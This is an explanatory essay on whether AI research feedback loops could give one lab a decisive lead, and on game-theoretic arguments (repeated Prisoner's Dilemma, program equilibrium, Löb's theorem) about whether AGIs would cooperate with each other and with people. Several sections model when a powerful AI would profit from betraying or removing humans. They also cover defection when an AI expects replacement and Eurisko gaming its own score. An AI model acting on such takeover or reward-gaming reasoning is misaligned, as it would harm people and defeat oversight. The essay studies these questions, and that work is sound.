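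These figures measure how much researchers use AI, which is a poor guide to how much it speeds up their research. If writing code takes half of a team's time and AI makes it instant, the team can at most double its output, because the other half takes as long as before. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, since people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argued for the same reason that eight times as much code need not mean eight times as much research.

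The researchers' own estimates aren't much better evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model in October estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these informal polls very little weight. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge such gains accurately.

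The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed its researchers and examined data on its unreleased models. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought perhaps 80% of the speed-up was due to AI, though it was very unsure of that number.

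Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists results that weaken the finding. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR also warned that the index uses tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. Both would make the speed-up look larger than it is.

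Anthropic's position changed over these months. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

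METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The evidence for a doubling is therefore much stronger than it was in August, but Anthropic's formal finding is partly a forecast.

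Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said this was partly because of commercial sensitivity and partly because explaining the speed-up might give other companies a road map, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. A leading laboratory does keep valuable discoveries to itself, as Yudkowsky expected in the 2008 debate. But Anthropic evidently thinks that rivals could use even a description of them, which is the kind of leak Hanson was counting on.

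The secrecy also makes the actual gap between companies hard to judge. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had kept its old pace apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October 2026. Each could still have taken several months to train if some of the training overlapped, but new models were arriving faster than Millidge's estimate suggests.

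### Whether the feedback sustains itself

A doubled pace does not show that *a* is above 1. METR was confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from growing its training compute faster than before. But compute was still growing at its usual rate, and whether *a* is above 1 depends on whether progress would keep speeding up if compute, staff and money all stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them academic economists, built a series of models to answer that question. In these models, *A* stands for algorithmic efficiency, which rises as it takes less computing power to reach a given level of capability. The training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. As algorithms improve, further improvements become harder to find, because researchers have usually found the easier ones already. But better algorithms also produce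 more capable AIs, which help with the search.

The authors measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs if

*e₁ + e₂ × e₃* is greater than 1.

Here *e₁* is the direct effect of current efficiency on the rate of improvement, *e₂* is the effect of efficiency on capability, and *e₃* is the effect of capability on the rate of improvement. The whole sum plays the same role as *a* in the simpler equation.

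Suppose *e₁* is 0.4 and *e₂* is 0.5. If *e₃* is 0.8, the sum *e₁* + *e₂e₃* is 0.8 and any acceleration dies away. If more capable AIs raise *e₃* to 1.4, the sum is 1.1 and the acceleration sustains itself. The same models show why I. J. Good's 1965 argument was incomplete. Even if machines did all the research, an intelligence explosion would not follow if the difficulty of finding good ideas rose fast enough.

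Cunningham and colleagues then estimated roughly, from published data, that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain had been about 9% a point. Over ten points, a 9% gain makes research 2.4 times as productive, compared with 4 times for a 15% gain. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough but was getting stronger. In a METR (2026) note about the paper, two of them called the estimate very loose and wrote that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

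*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) bases the test on a "reproduction number", *R*, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Suppose human work produces one unit of improvement in each development cycle, and each unit leads to *R* more in the next cycle, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research. If *R* is 0.5, total improvement per cycle goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, and settles at 2, double the original pace. If *R* is 1.1, it goes 1, 2.1, 3.3, 4.6 and keeps rising. Progress can therefore be fast while *R* is below 1, and *R* can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Yudkowsky made a similar point with the first nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons was only 1.0006 times the size of the last, yet the reaction doubled every two minutes.

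METR's finding fits either case. If it reflects an *R* of about 0.5, the pace would level off near its present rate, and a doubling of pace that every laboratory eventually reached would have a limited effect on the balance between them. If capability doubles every 16 weeks, a leader 16 weeks ahead is twice as capable as its rivals. If the leader then doubles its pace and its rivals do the same 16 weeks later, it would be four times as capable as they are, and matching it would take four equal rivals instead of two.

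One reason to expect progress to level off is that AIs may be making the easy improvements first. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach two metres soon strips the lower branches, and after that the harvest depends on people with ladders until someone builds a taller robot.

METR tried to measure such contributions with a contest in which programmers train a small language model as fast as they can. People had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours' work, the news site The Decoder reported. That comes to about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. METR then gave six AI models the same task, starting from an already highly optimised version, and AI agents had made only small contributions by that point. The models started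 from a contest record set in March 2026, so the result may not hold for models released later that year.

METR looked for other bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data at Anthropic, and saw no evidence of any that would stop further progress within twelve months. It had little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

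### Results that would show *a* above 1

The clearest test would be for a laboratory to hold its chips, staff and spending constant for a year or more. If each new generation of models still arrived faster than the last, or brought a larger gain in the same time, *a* would be above 1. For example, successive doublings of capability might take 16, 12, 9 and 7 weeks if *a* were 1.4, but 16, 18, 21 and 24 weeks if it were 0.8.

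Companies in a race have no reason to stop growing for an experiment, so researchers would have to estimate how much of the progress came from growing inputs and subtract it. Cunningham and colleagues list the data this would require, including the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the laboratories, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and the share of technical advances that AIs produced.

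A gain in research productivity that stayed above 15% per index point would also be good evidence, if it were measured by comparing similar projects done with and without AI rather than by researchers' impressions. The evidence would be more convincing if AIs were also improving at broad, useful work. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AIs might get much better at optimising AI research benchmarks without getting much better at anything else. Such an AI could consistently outscore its rivals without being better at defending itself or taking control.

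The value of *a* also depends on the scale. If a score rises by ten points each time an AI's ability doubles, then a steady ten points a year looks like *a* = 0 on the scale, although ability is growing exponentially, with *a* = 1. On such a scale, a rising number of points per year with constant inputs would indicate an *a* above 1. The 15% threshold is based on reading the Epoch index this way, since it links each extra point to a percentage gain.

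A rise above 1 might not last. Cunningham and colleagues note that the feedback can sustain itself for a time and then weaken as some input runs short. If every laboratory had the same spurt within a few weeks of each other, the balance between them would hardly change. But if one project's capability grew 256-fold before its rivals' spurts began, it might win control before they caught up, even if its growth stopped soon afterwards.

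## Whether repeated dealings would make AIs cooperative and moral

If no project gains a lead like that, AGIs of similar strength will have to deal with one another for years, whereas players in the basic Prisoner's Dilemma meet only once. Several people in the debate thought AIs would become cooperative, perhaps even moral, because they would keep meeting others who remembered how they had behaved.

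### The value of meeting again

In the earlier table, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose that after every round there is a chance *w* that the two will meet again, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then always defects.

A player who keeps cooperating gets 2 now, another 2 with probability *w*, another 2 with probability *w*², and so on. The average total is

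*2 + 2w + 2w² + … = 2/(1 − w)*.

A player who betrays the other gets 3 now and only 1 in every later round:

*3 + w + w² + … = 3 + w/(1 − w)*.

Cooperating is at least as good as betraying if 2/(1 − *w*) ≥ 3 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*w*, so *w* must be at least 1/2. If the chance of meeting again is 90%, cooperation is worth 20 and betrayal 12. If it is 25%, cooperation is worth about 2.7 and betrayal about 3.3.

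The threshold depends on the payoffs. Steve Omohundro's talk slides, *Complexity, Virtualization, and the Future of Cooperation*, use payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The gain from cheating is then smaller relative to the later loss, so the threshold falls to 1/3.

In another set of slides, Omohundro gives an example of cooperation failing. A mountain road in Italy had a short one-lane stretch, and drivers from opposite directions took turns. Then two drivers tried to beat each other through it and met in the middle, each honking for the other to back up. More cars crowded in behind them, and the authorities took three days to clear the jam. Two commuters who expected to meet there every morning would have had more reason to give way.

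A high enough *w* makes lasting cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect every time, neither gains by cooperating alone, however often they meet. Repetition can also support unfair arrangements. Suppose one player defects in every third round and the other keeps cooperating. The victim averages 4/3 points a round, which is still better than the 1 it would get if both always defected, so a patient victim may accept the arrangement. The exploiter averages 7/3, more than it would get by always cooperating.

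### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play the repeated game against one another. Fourteen entered the first tournament, with matches of 200 rounds and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which also give a threshold of 1/2. The winner was one of the simplest programs, Anatol Rapoport's Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament, in which players did not know when a match would end. It drew 62 entries, many designed with the first result in mind, and Tit for Tat won again. He credited its success to never defecting first, retaliating at once, forgiving, and being easy for other players to understand.

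Later work made Tit for Tat look less special. It can never outscore its opponent in a single match, because it defects only after the opponent does. It won by scoring fairly well against almost every opponent, so its success depended on which other strategies entered. In 2015 Amnon Rapoport and colleagues argued that its victories also depended on the tournaments' format and how Axelrod scored them.

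Tit for Tat also copes badly with mistakes. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other until another accident changes the pattern. In the early 1990s Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed that a more generous version, which lets about one defection in three go unpunished under Axelrod's payoffs, does better when players sometimes err. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player can adopt a rule which guarantees that its gains above the mutual defection payoff will be a fixed multiple of the other player's, whatever the other does.

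The most worrying result for a society of AGIs came from an anniversary tournament in 2004. A team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that recognised one another by their opening moves. Some then gave up points so that others could score more, and the team took the top three places. Many copies of one AI could do something similar, at the expense of everyone else in their population.

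### When the players know the last round

Cooperation can break down if both players know when the game will end. In a game of exactly ten rounds, nobody can punish a defection in the tenth, so both players defect then. Since that will happen whatever they do in the ninth, they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Omohundro notes that people don't always reason this way, and that 40% cooperated in one study. AGIs might be better at following the argument, and some would know which round was their last. For example, an AI whose owners had announced they would replace it on 31 December would have little reason to fear a partner's retaliation in January.

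In 1985 the mathematician Abraham Neyman showed that limited memory can restore cooperation. He modelled each player as a machine whose only memory is a fixed number of internal states. Suppose such a machine plays ten rounds against Tit for Tat with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. It can do better than constant cooperation only by cooperating nine times and defecting in the tenth round, which earns it one extra point. Defecting in both of the last two rounds gains nothing, since 3 + 1 equals 2 + 2, and starting earlier loses points.

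To defect only in the tenth round, the machine has to count the rounds, which takes ten states. A machine with nine or fewer states that keeps cooperating must return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself and never defects. Tit for Tat is therefore a best reply to itself as long as both machines have fewer states than there are rounds.

Neyman extended the result to machines with far more states than rounds. In Omohundro's outline of the method, each machine begins by sending a long coded sequence, or "calling card", and defects forever if the other doesn't send the same sequence back. Storing the possible cards takes up the memory that either machine would need to count the rounds to the end of the game. In a long enough game, the two get almost the full reward for cooperating.

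Omohundro recognised that the number of states is a poor measure of a real computer's limits. A memory of *n* bits has 2^*n* states, so 20 bits can count more than a million rounds. He suggested subtracting points for the memory and computation players use, and argued that counting the rounds would lose a player more than the one point gained by cheating at the end. That is doubtful if a point represents anything of value. An AGI that could gain a power station by cheating in the last round would not be deterred by needing 20 bits of memory. Cooperation is better protected when the parties do not know when their dealings will end, as is true of most trading partners and neighbouring countries.

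### Hall's evolved consciences

J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher who also wrote about AI, thought that something stronger than calculated restraint could evolve. In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall (2000) compared morality to language. Children are born ready to learn a grammar, and he thought they are also born ready to learn a moral code. A code gets people to act against their own interests and common sense, because groups whose members did so tended to prosper and spread. He thought that "the codes are smarter than the people are" because they also hold lessons about long-term effects that their followers don't understand.

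In an experiment described in Omohundro's slides, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A purely self-interested player would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below 20%, giving up money to punish unfairness, while chimpanzees accept low offers.

Suppose there are two societies of 100 AIs, with 90 rule-keepers in the first and 10 in the second. In each period, the number of rule-breakers in a society is multiplied by 1 plus the society's share of rule-keepers. The number of rule-keepers is multiplied by 0.1 less than that. After one period, the first society has 162 rule-keepers and 19 rule-breakers, and the second has 10 rule-keepers and 99 rule-breakers. The share of rule-keepers has fallen slightly within each society, but the overall share has risen from 50% to 59% because the society with more rule-keepers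 grew faster.

This mechanism needs several societies. With only one worldwide society of AGIs, the rule-keepers in this example would decline unless the others punished rule-breakers heavily enough to make up for the 0.1. Hall suggested that genes for following the rules and killing rule-breakers might have prospered in people.

Hall thought machines would evolve consciences by themselves in the long run, but that most societies of AIs would first die out because poor morals made them spend too much time fighting one another. "Personally I don't want to wait," he wrote. He wanted people to understand their own moral sense well enough to build it into machines. He warned against ordering AIs to treat people as a special case, since AIs cleverer than their makers would find loopholes. He thought their ethics would have to be as valuable to them as to people.

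Hall became very optimistic about the result. In a December 2006 lecture, also called *Ethics for Machines*, he said it was reasonable to expect that in 50 years AIs would be essentially the only really moral creatures, and that people would learn morals from them.

Hall's theory gives less reason for that hope than he suggests. The codes that survive are those that help a group prosper, and the group may not include everyone affected. He observed that many workable human codes set different duties towards fellows and strangers, and that slavery had been common. He expected groups to face pressure to include more people wherever competition for resources was mild, because larger groups gain from trade and security. AGIs that gained little from people and wanted their land and energy would not face that pressure. The AI entrepreneur Peter Voss, in *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*,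 objected that Hall had confused describing morals with recommending them, and had never justified treating a group's dynamism as the goal.

### Waser's pitchforks

In *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*, Waser (2008) responded to Omohundro's warning that AIs without explicit goals to the contrary would pursue resources as human sociopaths do. He offered people as the counterexample, and argued that any AI with enough foresight would realise that ignoring others works only for a short time before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches".

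In a later post on LessWrong, *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, he described cooperation and ethics as "stable attractors", meaning conditions that a society tends to return to after a disturbance. He argued that a rational community would punish unethical members, if only by refusing to help them, so each member would behave well to get help and avoid interference. He proposed to program this reasoning into an AI as its goals. One commenter replied that it was too confused for a person to follow, let alone to program into an AI.

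The pitchforks serve the same purpose as the threat of permanent defection in the repeated game. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman disputed that step in *Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence* (2010). According to Waser's summary in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (2014), they argued that the AI might be too powerful for people to threaten.

*Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon 2010), a blog post about a talk by Fox, explains the distinction behind the objection. An AI may be good to others because that serves its other goals, or because being good to them is one of its goals. The first kind of benevolence depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward the AI, which people may be unable to do to a superintelligence. LessWrong's wiki entry *Benevolence*, which Fox edited, adds that such an AI is unlikely to move from the first kind to the second. People who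 cooperate for advantage sometimes come to value cooperation for its own sake, but an AI pursuing some other goal would usually refuse that change, as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill.

### When one player can remove the other

The earlier calculation assumed that a betrayed player stays in the game and punishes the traitor by holding it to 1 point a round. Suppose instead that the stronger player can use its betrayal to remove the weaker one for good. It gets 3 in that round, and then *g* points in every later round from what it can make of everything by itself. Removing the other is worth

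*3 + gw/(1 − w)*,

and living with the other is still worth 2/(1 − *w*). Living together is at least as good only if *w*(3 − *g*) is 1 or more.

| Points per round alone (*g*) | Chance of meeting again needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 67% |
| 1.9 | 91% |
| 2 or more | no chance below 100% is enough |

The first row is the ordinary repeated game. Once the stronger player does as well alone as it did with a partner, no prospect of future dealings will restrain it. Above that point, caring more about the future makes removing the partner more attractive. If *g* is 2.5, removal is worth 1.5 points more than living together when *w* is 50%, and 5.5 points more when *w* is 90%.

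Fox and Shulman's objection applies mainly to dealings between AGIs and people, or between one AGI that has become far more powerful and the rest. It does little to weaken Waser's argument about equals, who can't easily remove one another. The replies to the objection are reasons to think that *g* is small, or that removing the other side would take a lot of resources or be risky.

### Replies to the objection

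Waser replied that an AI would do worse alone. He cited Scott Page, a social scientist who argues that diverse groups solve problems better, and claimed that the advantages of many diverse minds over one immense mind would "always *eventually* make sociability a stronger drive than sociopathy", whether or not anyone could threaten the AI. He is claiming that *g* is below 2. That may be true of minds in general, but it doesn't follow that the other minds must be human. An AGI that wanted variety could build a thousand different AIs and run them on the power that people now use.

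He then conceded that, in practice, an AI that was not evolved enough, with badly designed motives, "could easily be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem". He thought people mostly behave well because of moral emotions such as guilt and shame, which they can't rewrite. He wanted AIs to have equally fixed emotions, including a rule that no AI should want to be without peers.

Waser took a warning from Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that could revise its own rules. Douglas Lenat, who wrote it, noticed that one new rule had reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat eventually had to keep a small part of the code where the program couldn't change it. Waser therefore relies on designers to build the right emotions into AIs and protect them, and repeated dealings only reinforce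 the result.

Shulman (2010), writing separately about Omohundro's drives, suggested that the danger falls when an AI is unsure of winning. Such an AI would compare the value it expects from cooperating with the values of a successful attack and a failed one. Suppose it values complete victory at 100, a failed attack at 0 and peace at 70. It will attack only if its chance of success is above 70%. If its wants are so modest that it values peace at 99, it needs a chance above 99%. Shulman suggested that if people can't make AIs reliably safe, they might still reduce the risk by building AIs whose demands are easy to satisfy. This helps only while victory is uncertain, because an AI that was sure of winning would attack for even a small gain.

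More recently, *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applied the economics of rulers and their subjects to superintelligence. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, uses a simple model to argue that even a greedy superintelligence would refrain from "full predation" under surprisingly weak conditions. One of his reasons is what economists call an all-encompassing interest. A bandit who stays and rules, unlike one who takes everything and moves on, has reason to leave his subjects enough to keep producing.

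Suppose an AI could seize people's wealth once for 300 units, or leave them to work and take 40 units a year. If it expects a 95% chance each year that the arrangement will last another year, the yearly income is worth 40/0.05, or 800 units, so taxing is better than robbing. But if the AI could make 60 units a year from people's land and machines after removing the people, taking everything would be better. Thompson's argument is therefore strongest while people produce more than an AI could in their place.

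### Mutually Assured Distraction

Omohundro's Mutually Assured Distraction, in which each side wears the other out with puzzles, would make it harder for one system to remove another. He argued in his slides on complexity that even physical conflict between very advanced systems would become a contest over information. A projectile hurts a defender who doesn't see it coming, but one who detects it and is ready can capture it and gain its matter and energy. An attack therefore works only if it contains something the defender doesn't know.

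A defender could also scramble its stored energy in a pattern that looked random to anyone without the key, making it useless to a thief. A weaker agent could even set the stronger one a random problem and refuse to cooperate until the stronger one solved it.

While the conflict lasted, neither side could safely use the most efficient design, because a compact, regular system that uses little energy would be very vulnerable. Both would therefore do better to make peace and return to efficient designs.

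In the formula, distraction lowers the attacker's payoff. When *g* is 2.5 and *w* is 90%, removing the other player is worth 25.5 and living with it is worth 20. If fighting through its defences reduces the payoff by more than 5.5, the stronger side does better to leave it alone. So the weaker side's ability to lower the attacker's payoff can matter more than the chance of meeting again.

The physical defences in Omohundro's slides assume machines built with every atom in its planned place, which nobody can yet make. Such defences might protect AGIs from one another. People could not protect their own bodies this way, and an attacker could harm them with something as simple as a gas. However, AIs that had promised to defend people might use these defences on their behalf.

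### What language models do in these games

Since 2023 researchers have put language models, the kind of AI behind most current chatbots, into games like these. Early experiments found that models could cooperate but often failed to. In a simulated fishery by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues in 2024, five AI agents shared a lake that held up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they fished and talked, and the remaining fish then doubled, up to the lake's limit, so together the agents could take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. The best of the 15 models tested kept the fish from dying out in fewer than 54% of runs.

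Pedro Curvo and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with additional models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, and also ran it with instructions in Japanese. Large models could manage the lake without help, but smaller ones failed unless the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did. When large and small models shared a lake, the better ones led the others to fish with more restraint, so cooperation continued with new partners.

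Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado found the opposite pattern in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025). In one game, each player had 100 points and could keep them or put them in a pool that the researchers doubled and shared equally. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while its o1 model, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed 20%. Reasoning models from other companies also tended to cooperate less, and were less willing to give up points to punish cheats.

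The players in that game met only once, so keeping the points was the best selfish choice, and o1 could have just been better at finding it. Results from repeated games are more troubling for Waser's claim. Groups with more reasoning models earned less in total, and the ordinary models in mixed groups became less cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, models chose between a group that could punish its members and one that could not. Reasoning models in the o1 series struggled to cooperate, while some ordinary models contributed at a high level throughout. More capable models seemed better at avoiding a shared disaster in the fishery, but these games suggest that more reasoning can make a model less generous.

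In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran evolutionary tournaments like Axelrod's, mainly varying the chance that players would meet again. They entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alongside Tit for Tat and other classic strategies, and the models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Strategies that scored well became more common in the next phase. In the harshest tournament, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, so *w* was 25%, well below the threshold of 1/2.

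Google's Gemini models adapted by exploiting cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and did disastrously among defectors as a result. Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to restore cooperation after a betrayal. The models behaved in persistently different ways under the same incentives, which suggests that their training mattered as much as the game. Most of the models entered were small and cheap, so the differences may not hold for stronger ones.

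A group that included Nowak tested five models on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (2026). The group described the game in neutral words so that the models would be less likely to recognise it and repeat a textbook answer. They varied the payoffs, the chance of another round, the framing, and whether the players knew which round was the last. All the models responded sensibly to many of these changes, but none was consistent across all of them. A model that cooperates under one description of a game may therefore not cooperate under another.

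Late in 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of 12 agents play a game of giving over ten generations, passing the most successful agents' strategies on to the next generation. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, but groups of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not. Claude's results also varied with how the first generation began. This roughly matches Hall's prediction that some societies would find a working moral code and others would not.

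Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) studied something easier, the choice of a shared name. In populations of 24 to 200 agents, random pairs each picked a name and earned points if they matched. The agents remembered only their own recent meetings, yet whole populations settled on one name. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama. A committed minority that always used a different name could change the convention once it was large enough, and the size it needed varied widely between models. The agents had no temptation to cheat, so the experiment shows that a norm can form without anyone in charge, but not that selfish agents would keep to it.

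A much larger population appeared in January 2026 with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that soon claimed 1.5 million members. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li et al., 2026) found that individual agents there changed very little in response to those they dealt with, and that the network developed no shared memory or lasting leaders. The security company Wiz found about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million accounts. Because one person can create dozens of agents, Moltbook lacks the fixed identities that Brin thought AIs would need before they had reputations to protect.

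In most of these games no player could remove another. Payne came closer to allowing this in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), where GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the 21 games, and no model ever chose to give way completely. The games were few, and a model playing a leader in a simulation may not act as it would with real weapons. Still, GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end and escalated sharply when it knew there was a deadline, which fits the theory that cooperation breaks down when players know which round is the last.

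## How AIs that can read each other's code could bind themselves to cooperate

Cooperation that depends on future dealings breaks down when both sides know they won't meet again. AIs might manage to cooperate even then, because one program could show another its code, and the other could work out what that code will do. A person who promises to keep a bargain can offer only their word and their record.

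*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the example of two charitable funds run by AIs, each with a final $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent fighting global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units and places no value on cleaning the other's. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000. If only one cleans its streets, it gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and because this is the last of their money, neither can punish the other later.

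### Programs that look for copies of themselves

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a computer program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In Tennenholtz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player could gain by replacing only their own.

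Suppose a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both players submit this program, the texts match and each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who changed gets at most 1. Neither gains by changing, even though they play only once. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, with 1 point each, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

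Tennenholtz proved that the same method works for any game. Players can agree on any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its score. Each program contains the agreed plan, plus a punishment for any player whose program differs. The method can lock in unfair deals as well as fair ones, much as repetition can. Two players could agree that A will defect a third of the time while B always cooperates, and B would still do worse by submitting a different program, since A's program would then hold B to 1 point.

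A trivial difference defeats the copy test. If one program has an extra comment, or one is in Python and the other in C++, they defect against each other. The two charities' AIs would fail the test because each needs code for its own town. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, calls a program that uses this test CliqueBot and traces it to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. It compares a world full of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A designer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to know about them in advance.

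Programmers who have tried to do better in real contests have struggled. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), code analysis worked so badly in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan describes another contest in which many programs looked for a particular string of characters that meant "I will cooperate with you". As he says, this doesn't quite make sense, since a program can contain the string and defect anyway. But he thinks such tricks can be better than nothing for a program with little time to analyse its opponent.

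### Running the other program

A program could also find out what its opponent will do by running it. But if both programs do this, each runs a copy of the other, which runs a copy of the first, and neither ever finishes.

Oesterheld found a simple solution in 2019. His program cooperates outright 1% of the time. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one copy cooperates outright. The copy simulating it then cooperates too, and so on back up the chain, so both players always cooperate.

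With a 1% chance of stopping at each step, the chain averages 100 runs. Raising the chance to 40% would cut that to 2.5, and cooperating would still score better than defecting. An opponent that always defected would get 3 points 40% of the time and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.8, compared with 2 for cooperating. At 50% or above, defecting would score at least as well. Even a small chance of unconditional cooperation lets a defector sometimes exploit the program.

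### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

FairBot, the main program in LaVictoire and colleagues' paper, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. It searches for the proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express facts about programs because a program's text can be turned into a number. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that is going to defect, so nobody can exploit it.

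Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so the natural guess is that both proof searches fail and both programs defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports putting the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom, himself included, got it wrong at first. The two programs cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

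Write □φ for "there is a proof of φ", and read the arrow → as "if … then". Löb's theorem is:

*If the system proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.*

The formula □φ → φ means "if φ has a proof, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, a system can prove this formula only for statements that it can already prove, though it seems that a reliable system ought to be able to prove it for any statement. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If the axioms could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", they could prove the hypothesis itself, even if it were false.

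The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ". The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose ψ has a proof. The system can then prove what ψ amounts to, □ψ → φ. It can also check the proof of ψ, and so prove □ψ. Putting these together gives a proof of φ. Therefore □ψ → □φ.
2. The theorem starts from the assumption that the system proves □φ → φ. Combining this with step 1 gives □ψ → φ.
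3. That is exactly what ψ amounts to, so the system has now proved ψ.
4. Since ψ has a proof, □ψ is true, and by step 2 so is φ.

Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. LaVictoire and colleagues prove both as follows.

| What the system can prove | Why |
|---|---|
| □*A* → *B*, and □*B* → *A* | This is how the two programs work |
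| If □*A* and □*B*, then *A* and *B* | From the line above |
| □(*A* and *B*) → □*A* and □*B* | A proof of both statements proves each one |
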